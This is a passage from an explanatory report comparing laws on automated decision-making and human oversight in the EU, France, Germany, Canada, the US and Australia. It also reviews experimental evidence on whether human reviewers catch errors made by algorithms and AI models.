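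Under the Act, inference separates AI from other software. Recital 12 names two groups of techniques that enable inference: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded. The recital excludes systems that only execute operations under rules defined by people. A system built on written rules may therefore count as AI or fall outside the definition. The guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, which would include MYCIN, but not a database search for everyone who bought a product last month.

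The line is hard to apply to benefit software. A programmer could write the three rules of the invented housing benefit as ordinary code, which the computer executes in order, or put them in a knowledge base and let an inference engine chain them together. Either way, the parent earning €1,250 gets €280. The guidelines list knowledge bases, deductive engines and chaining among AI techniques, but they classify fixed rules written by people as basic data processing.

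Some of the Commission's examples also conflict. The guidelines include "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, yet exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves. They also count expert systems as AI, but mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". When the EU revised the Act in 2026, it added a list of technical categories for the bodies that assess high-risk products, including one for symbolic AI and expert systems. Lawmakers evidently expect some rule-based software to count as AI, but the list doesn't help determine which.

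The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, and its guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU Court of Justice can settle these cases.

### An averaging calculator and a risk score

People chose every step in an income-averaging calculator like Robodebt's, and the software only does the arithmetic. It is almost certainly basic data processing, so the AI Act would not require human oversight of it, regardless of how many unlawful debts it raised.

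Adding a learned component could change whether the system counts as an AI system. If the authority had used a trained model to match employers' names in two sets of records, the system as a whole might have counted as one because of the name matching, even though the averaging caused the harm.

A logistic risk score is harder to classify. One paragraph of the guidelines appears to exclude it from the definition. That paragraph excludes systems that improve, speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that such systems can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this. Statisticians have used logistic regression for decades, and French officials have used a score of this kind since 2010.

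However, the paragraph belongs to a passage about software that speeds up calculations, such as models that approximate cloud physics in weather simulations or help satellites allocate bandwidth. The Cnaf's score instead selects households for inspection. Elsewhere, the guidelines count fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as AI, and the Cnaf trained its score in much the same way, on files that inspectors had already checked.

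The guidelines also exclude simple prediction systems, but their examples are very simple, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A formula that weighs 17 facts about a household does more than that. The French score is therefore better read as an AI system, though a provider could quote a sentence from the guidelines to argue otherwise.

If the courts took the other view, an authority could avoid the Act's duties by choosing logistic regression over a slightly more complex model, such as the explainable boosting machine in Amsterdam's Smart Check. This might encourage authorities to use readable models, as Rudin recommends. But a family facing a home visit would lose the Act's protection because of a technical choice that did not affect the visit.

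### France's limit on self-learning algorithms

In its decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council accepted a law allowing public authorities to base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm. However, it ruled out using algorithms for this purpose if they can revise their own rules without the control and approval of the authority responsible. The authority must also understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case.

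If the housing authority retrained its fitted score every night and automatically used the new weights, an applicant might qualify on Monday and be ineligible on Tuesday without any official having approved the change. The authority couldn't make such a score the sole basis for its decisions, but it could if officials tested and approved each version before use.

Freezing a model satisfies only part of the ruling. A frozen deep neural network can't revise its own rules, but the authority may still be unable to explain a refusal in enough detail. The limit applies only where the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision. The Cnaf's score helps inspectors choose which households to inspect, so it would probably fall outside the limit even if the Cnaf retrained it more often.

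### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, whatever type of system makes them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. If software automatically refuses the invented parent a benefit because she earns €1,401, Article 22 covers the refusal whether it came from a written rule or a fitted score.

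European data protection authorities have read the article as a prohibition, so people don't have to object before it protects them. An organisation may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A parliament can also pass a law that lets a benefits office refuse claims by computer, but that law must provide suitable safeguards of its own.

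Under the authorities' 2017 guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token review, so the article still covers a decision if an employee signs whatever the software produces. Since *SCHUFA*, a score can itself also count as a decision.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority (CNIL), traces the case to a 2020 complaint from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association representing more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands.

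Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it detected signs of fraud, and sometimes permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no person took part in these decisions and that they significantly affected drivers, who couldn't earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, according to a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*.

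Uber's fine is the second-largest under the GDPR (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The only larger one, €1.2 billion against Meta, was for transferring data to the United States. Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters that it strongly disagreed and that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute decisions (*Netherlands*, 2026).

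By the time a driver can appeal a deactivation, they have started to lose income. The authority found that Uber did not have someone examine the evidence before blocking each account, which weakens its defence.

In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for a person to look at their case, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. This is a reason to keep Article 22 as a prohibition, since a right that people must invoke does little for those who don't know they have it.

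In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the article as a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR amendments in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The United Kingdom has already moved in this direction. Its version of the GDPR has allowed significant automated decisions subject to safeguards since 5 February 2026, with stricter rules for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

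### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, applies to software that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process. This includes cases in which an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive also applies regardless of the technique used. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes it as covering "automated systems (including AI)". A federal department would therefore have to assess a calculator that computes averages as well as a risk score produced by machine learning.

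The department does this with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the department must publish the results before the system goes into production and update them when the system's functions or scope change. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment considers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. It also considers how long the effects last and whether they are reversible.

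The answers produce a percentage score that places the system at one of four levels. These are the main differences in oversight under the directive:

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Peer review | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 25% | Slight, brief and reversible | None required | Software |
| 2 | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | Software |
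| 3 | 51–75% | Serious, continuing and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person |
| 4 | Over 75% | Very serious, permanent and irreversible | At least two experts | A person |

Reviewers can come from other government bodies, universities, civil society organisations or private companies, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A reviewer who knows benefits law could catch a mistake like income averaging before the system launches and harms anyone. Requiring a person to make each decision is a separate safeguard that takes effect only once cases arrive.

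The levels make the duties easy to look up, but they create a sharp cut-off. With a score of 50% the software may decide alone, while at 51% a person must make every final decision. The department answers the questions itself, so it may be tempted to choose answers that keep the score at 50% or lower.

An older version of the instructions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* makes this worse. It requires departments that don't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm, but it can understate the risk when the question is about harm. For example, a department that didn't know how long a wrong refusal would affect people would score as if the effects were brief.

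The directive was still part of federal practice in 2026. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) tells departments to become familiar with it before they adopt AI. The directive doesn't bind private companies or provincial governments.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, adds requirements for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

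Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train their operators and arrange suitable human oversight. They must also give people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt these practices and required them to stop using systems that did not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

The memorandum also uses a technical test and, like the AI Act, excludes software whose behaviour depends only on rules written by people. Unlike the Act, it states that no system is too simple to count as AI. A logistic score that a federal agency trained on old claims would therefore clearly qualify, whereas the EU guidelines leave room to dispute whether regression counts.

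The memorandum would not cover Michigan's MiDAS, both because the system's false fraud findings came from a written rule and because a state agency ran it. A federal agency could also automate a faulty rule without triggering the memorandum's duties, though other laws on benefits and appeals would still apply.

### Discretion in German law

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, limits full automation according to how much judgment the law leaves to officials. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is the power to choose between several lawful outcomes. An authority has a margin of assessment when courts leave some of the evaluation to it, as they often do with examination marks.

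Suppose one provision grants a permit to every applicant who meets three listed conditions, and another provides that the authority "may" waive the fee for hardship. Legislation could allow software to issue the permit, but an official would have to decide on the waiver. The same would apply whether the software used written rules or a learned model.

This test matches the strengths of rule-based systems quite well, since people can check a fixed condition more easily than a program's assessment of hardship. But it doesn't account for how much harm a decision could do. Software may be allowed to refuse a permit that someone needs to earn a living, because the conditions are fixed, while an official has to decide whether to waive a €20 fee, because that takes judgment.

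For social benefits, Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code permits full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated procedure would miss. This addresses a weakness of income averaging, because the authority would have to consider a claimant's explanation that she had earned all her money in half the year.

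### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act has the most detailed description of what an overseer must be able to do. The provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the software, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system), or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

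- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

If an official uses the fitted housing score as a high-risk system, she needs to know certain facts to interpret a score of 0.69 correctly. These are that the cut-off is 0.70, that the model ignores savings, and whether the model learned from claims made when rents were lower. The software must let her grant the claim despite the score, and someone must be able to switch the score off if it starts producing an unusual number of refusals for parents.

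Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each case. An authority might be able to comply by monitoring the system and giving officials the power to intervene, if this suits the risks. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate.

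The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker whose manager forbids her to override the system's score lacks that authority, even if the software has an override button. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

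The record-keeping duty looks weak in comparison. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Some faults last much longer, such as the 850-day failure of Boston's lead-test alert. For benefit decisions, an authority should keep the logs at least until the appeal deadline has passed, and probably for several years after that.

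The Act's duty on automation bias is also modest. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, which is easier than making sure they resist it.

### When the high-risk duties apply

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that would supervise and assess the systems were behind schedule. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

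The new date for the listed uses, which include public benefits, recruitment and credit scoring, is 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, it is 2 August 2028. The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, except for some new bans that start in December 2026.

If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the duties apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely. A benefits office that starts using a risk-scoring system the same month would have until August 2030 to comply, provided it doesn't significantly change the design before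 then.

If the Cnaf's inspection score counts as high-risk AI, the current version could be close to retirement before the duties for high-risk systems apply to it. Until then, the people it selects for inspection depend on the GDPR, French law and the Cnaf's own checks for protection.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty to prepare staff. Organisations used to have to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. However, the Omnibus made it easier to look for discrimination by allowing organisations that use AI to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission covers only AI systems and models, so an authority that wanted to test an averaging calculator for bias would need another legal basis.

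### Australia's plans

Australia is still working on general rules. In July 2026, iTnews reported that the federal government was planning a federal framework to regulate automated decision-making. A disability-insurance bill has also raised the question of automating evaluative judgments.

An evaluative judgment requires someone to weigh evidence against a broad standard. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, for example, pays for supports that are "reasonable and necessary". Software can easily check whether an applicant was under the age limit when she applied, but whether she needs 10 or 15 hours of help a week depends on her home, her family and how her condition varies.

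The strongest reason to automate such judgments is consistency, since two officials may give similar people very different support. But software can make these judgments only if someone first turns the standard into a formula or trains a model on past decisions. A questionnaire might give points for each difficulty and convert the total into hours of help. The person who chose the points would have made much of the judgment in advance, without meeting any applicants. This is Citron's concern about programmers making policy, and it applies even if an official signs the result.

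From 10 December 2026, Australia will also require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. An averaging calculator is a computer program, so this definition avoids the AI Act's problem with written rules. However, the duty only requires disclosure, so an organisation could accurately describe a faulty program without anyone checking its results.

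### Which laws reach a written rule?

| Law | What triggers the duty | Does it cover purely rule-based software? | Main oversight duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI technique and a high-risk use | Only if the software infers, as some expert systems do | People able to understand, override and stop the system |
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Yes | Prohibition with exceptions; human intervention on request where the basis is contract or consent |
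| France, 2018 ruling | Algorithm as the sole basis for an administrative decision | The duty to explain does; the limit on self-revision doesn't affect fixed rules | Official control and approval of changes |
| Germany, section 35a | Fully automated administrative decision | Yes | An official decides where there is discretion or a margin of assessment |
| Canada's directive | Software that makes or supports a federal administrative decision | Yes | Peer review from level 2; a person decides at levels 3 and 4 |
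| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI technique and a high-impact federal use | No | Testing, monitoring, human oversight and appeals |
| Australia's Privacy Act, from December 2026 | Computer program involved in a significant decision | Yes | Disclosure only |

The AI Act probably would not cover a European benefits office that automated income averaging, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply if the software issued debts without human involvement. The office would then need a law that authorised the automation and protected the people affected.

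An official might consider each debt and sometimes cancel one, but always accept the calculator's income figures. Her involvement may be meaningful enough to take the decision outside Article 22, unless a court extends the reasoning in *SCHUFA* to those figures. If so, a claimant in the EU would depend mainly on ordinary administrative law and on the official, who could check every division by 26 and still miss a wrong income figure because the arithmetic was correct. Canada's directive would still cover the calculator because it supports her decision.

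## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

An official reviewing a debt calculated from averaged income needs the claimant's payslips, which the calculator never used, and permission to rely on them instead of the calculator's result. Laws and policies often require a person to check a system's output without ensuring that the person has the information or the authority to correct it.

### What a reviewer needs

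A reviewer who sees only a model's score and inputs can do little more than repeat the calculation. In the invented housing score, a parent earning €1,300 and paying €560 in rent gets a probability of 0.69, just below the cut-off. The score and the three facts behind it give the reviewer no grounds to disagree with a refusal. If she also reads the application letter, she may learn that the parent's working hours are about to fall, which the model can't take into account.

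A reviewer with 90 refusals to confirm in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has five minutes for each. If reading the letter properly takes 20 minutes, she can manage 22 files and has to take the other 68 on trust. She also needs to be competent, which here means knowing benefits law and that the model ignores savings. She needs the authority to change the result, and she must not be penalised for using it. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing takes a page of written reasons and a talk with her manager, she will probably agree more often than she should.

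Sterz and colleagues (2024) give a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They think an overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Intentions are easy to forget, but they matter because a reviewer with time and authority may still care most about clearing the queue.

Even a well-equipped reviewer can make things worse. Suppose a system gets 200 of 10,000 claims wrong and reviewers correct half of those. If they also overturn 2% of the 9,800 correct outputs, they fix 100 claims and spoil 196, leaving 296 wrong decisions instead of 200. Review reduces the number of errors only if

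$c \times e > w \times (1 - e)$

where $e$ is the system's error rate, $c$ is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and $w$ is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Here $w$ would have to be below about 1%. If the system got 20% of claims wrong, the same reviewers would fix 1,000 and spoil only 160. They would be a useful check on a poor system but would do harm when checking a good one.

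### Experiments with officials, recruiters and lenders

Automation bias has an opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child-protection staff in Pennsylvania, summarises earlier research on both. Complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on software, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisations' responsibility for decisions made with software, adds that a lighter mental workload reduces automation bias. A busy benefits office where nobody checks reviewers' approvals therefore seems especially prone to it.

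*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' employment, using a score that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that human experts had. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the experts.

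The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more willing to follow an unfavourable score if it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the score came from software or experts. The third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found neither effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made officials more alert to discrimination.

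These results are only partly reassuring. Participants didn't trust software more than experts, but people may trust both too much. The civil servants also knew that nobody would lose a job, and they may become less cautious as memories of the scandal fade.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a biased model. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory model or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either model, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias when they used the fair model, though their own prejudices still affected them. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.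 The researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

In that experiment, improving the model did more good than relying on a person to correct it. This makes sense because a recruiter who sees the model select one man over one woman may find that one choice reasonable.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experiments with doctors measure the effect of wrong advice more directly, because the researchers know the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but they were still right only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82%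 when it was correct.

Advice from a language model can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a small randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had received 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from a language model. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

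No real patient was at risk in this trial, and doctors may be more careful when one is. Still, training alone did not keep them from missing errors. Better models may not solve the problem either, because a reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

### When people and models did better together

Mammography also provides one of the best examples of radiologists working successfully with AI. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the highest-scoring scans, and one read each of the others. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0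 under standard screening. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and false alarms rose only slightly.

This is compatible with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who planted wrong suggestions to see how radiologists would respond. The Swedish trial instead measured the overall result of using a system that was usually right. A system can improve decisions on average and still mislead its reviewers when it makes a mistake.

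A language model can also help on some tasks. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage patients' care. Those who could use GPT-4, an older language model, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources. They spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County caught errors in the glass-box risk score described earlier. A technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Unlike the reviewer of the housing score, they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves.

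These successes are not typical. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combinations also did better when the person alone was more accurate than the software. This fits the formula above, because a more accurate reviewer will fix many errors and spoil few correct outputs.

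### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks governments trust human reviewers far too much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies that require human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion or have meaningful input. All of them rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

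Green argues that the evidence contradicts the assumption that human reviewers catch an algorithm's errors. Advice from an algorithm can make people's predictions more accurate, but when people depart from that advice, they are usually wrong. Police officers have followed incorrect advice even when their job was to oversee the algorithm. American judges often depart from risk scores, typically in harmful ways. Giving reviewers more discretion may therefore replace the software's errors with their own.

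His second argument is that the requirement can give a faulty system legitimacy. An agency criticised for using such a system can reply that an official makes the final decision, and this may be legally sufficient. The requirement then makes it easier to introduce a system that nobody should use, and shifts responsibility to the official. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the person takes the blame for something they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

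Green's remedy is institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public must then be able to review this justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. For example, an office that wanted officials to confirm fraud scores would have to test whether those officials catch incorrect scores before relying on them as a safeguard.

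Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that, besides correcting errors, a reviewer can give someone a hearing, explain a decision, slow down a hasty process or take responsibility. On this view, lawmakers should specify which of these they want and equip the reviewer to do it. A claimant may reasonably want to speak to an official even if the official is no more accurate than the software.

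Institutions can fail too, as when Robodebt went through Cabinet and continued after an Ombudsman reviewed its business rules. However, Green's demand for evidence would have exposed a weakness in many oversight policies, because few laws require an agency to test its reviewers, even though it easily can. His proposal is most convincing as an addition to review of individual cases, because a household that has just lost its benefit can't wait for a public debate about the software.

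### Australia's aged-care assessments

In aged care, Australia stopped letting reviewers correct the software's result. Since 1 November 2025, older people who want government-funded care at home have had to be assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An assessor interviews the person and records the answers, and software assigns one of eight funding levels, which range from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a result one level too low can leave people with 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year less than they need. A second algorithm sets their priority in the queue.

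The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released emails and guidance about the IAT under freedom-of-information law. They describe three layers in the classification:

1. The first identifies what the person is able to do.
2. The second considers how well existing help already meets her needs.
3. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than those of similar people.

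An official explained in an email that the Aged Care Rules 2025 contain the first two layers but not the regression equations in the third, so an applicant who read the Rules couldn't have calculated her own level. The classification combines written rules with what looks like a glass-box model. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the department insists it is simply a "classification algorithm" and doesn't use AI.

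The data came from 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. According to Hindustan Times, there is no public evidence that anyone compared the results with the care people later received and how well that care worked. Experts instead estimated how much support people would need. If the equations were fitted to those estimates, expert opinion served as a proxy for need. The tool also draws on 11 questionnaires, each with its own error rate.

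A consultancy, Taylor Fry, reviewed the trial data for the department. It noted that assessors had rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before letting it affect funding. Its opinion relied partly on the possibility that a person would still make the final decision, and the consultancy did not examine whether the system was good enough to work without one.

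The department's guidance of May 2025 still allowed assessors to override the classification. A Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove this power was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Under the November 2025 manual, assessors may override the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but must accept it for ongoing home support. The department monitors overrides through its contracts with assessment organisations, though it promised to take a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted.

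Aged Care Minister Sam Rae defended the arrangement by saying that the algorithm relies on what assessors record (HelloCare, 2026). Assessors therefore supply the information but have no authority to correct the result, even though they meet the applicant and may know that the software has underestimated her needs. They could still try to change the level by changing the answers they record, which would make the records less reliable.

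The department's best argument is consistency. Funding is limited, and two assessors might give similar people very different amounts. Green's evidence that overrides are usually wrong gives the policy some support, but it can't show that this algorithm is more accurate than these assessors, and the department has not published a comparison. The department could have allowed overrides with written reasons and had independent clinicians examine a sample of disagreements.

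People can ask the department to reconsider a classification within 28 days, and about 800 had done so by the time of the Hindustan Times article. Aged Care Guide reports the results of some of these requests. The department confirmed 92 decisions, changed or set aside 132, and rejected 102 requests because they had no legal standing. Applicants withdrew another 215. Excluding the rejected and withdrawn requests, the department changed or set aside 59% of the 224 decisions. That rate can't be applied to all classifications, because people with doubtful results are more likely to ask for a review. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may indicate a flaw in the system. A low rate would be weaker evidence that this system works well, because applicants often don't know how the software reached its result.

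The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department cited its 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, but the Ombudsman replied that these trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, as UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports. This matters because his main recommendation, a human override, depends on the competence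 of the person using it.

The Ombudsman called the IAT a "technological black box", but a department official had written that it was not a black-box model. Both can be right, because an expert could probably read the equations but outsiders had not seen them. The department published information about the classification on 6 October, though it is unclear whether experts can reproduce a result from it. The Ombudsman did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy, so nobody yet knows how often it is wrong.

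He recommended a law allowing officials to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, had already introduced a bill in June to restore the override, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The Senate has passed it but the government is blocking it in the lower house, according to a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee has also called for an immediate change in the law.

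The government instead plans a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year. The new route will help some people, but only after the result, when an older person may already be waiting for care she needs.

### Matching the check to the error

Giving assessors an override would help with unusual cases, but other errors need other checks. For example, a 2022 change in Australian law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payment after she failed to meet her obligations. Nobody added this step to the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. Officials still decided whether each person had a reasonable excuse, but did not consider whether to cancel the payment, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

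The error went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers came across it while advising on something else. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. It had itself developed the change in the law, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* notes, but wrongly assumed that the staff who drafted the law knew how the software worked. Asking officials to look at each case more carefully would probably not have helped, because each case followed the procedure on their screens, and finding the error required comparing that procedure with the new law.

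| Error | What the reviewer of one case sees | Check more likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule conflicts with the law | A correct application of the rule | Lawyers and programmers compare rule and law whenever either changes |
| A written rule overlooks a type of household | Perhaps one strange refusal | Invented test cases, then a search for everyone in the same position |
| The record contains a wrong fact | A contradiction, if she has the documents | Case review or appeal |
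| A learned model misjudges scattered cases | A plausible score | Officials decide a random sample again without seeing the score |
| A learned model makes more errors about one group | One plausible decision | Comparison of error rates between groups |

Reviewers of a rule-based system often help most by reporting strange cases to someone who can examine the rule. An office should also count the overrides for each rule. Ten overrides spread across 50 rules may mean little, but ten that all concern shared custody suggest a fault in the shared-custody rule.

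For a learned model, the sample has to include cases the model did not flag. In the earlier fraud example, the model flagged 1,140 of 10,000 claims and missed 40 improper ones. Reviewers who check only the flagged claims will never see those 40. If they also check a random 500 of the 8,860 unflagged claims, they have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the missed claims. They should decide the sampled cases before they see the model's output, so that it can't influence them.

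A random sample of 500 claims may include only ten people with a legal guardian. To compare small groups like this with others, the office can draw extra cases from them and weight the results when it calculates the overall rate.

An office can also test its reviewers by occasionally giving them outputs it knows to be wrong. If they catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 28% and 54%. The office should also count how often reviewers overturn correct outputs, since review can do more harm than good. It must remove the planted errors before any decision takes effect so that they never reach a real applicant.

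## How much oversight should a given system get?

An agency that samples decisions, plants errors and compares groups for every piece of software will soon run out of staff, so it has to choose which systems deserve the effort. People disagree about how to choose. Some consider only what an output does to people, while others also consider how the software works. Still others think the agency should compare software with the officials it would replace.

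### Consequence alone

The case for basing oversight only on consequences is that oversight exists to protect people from harm. A family that wrongly loses €280 a month is equally short of money whether a programmer mistyped an income limit or a model misclassified the claim. Because the harm is the same, the argument goes, the family deserves the same protection whichever technique was used.

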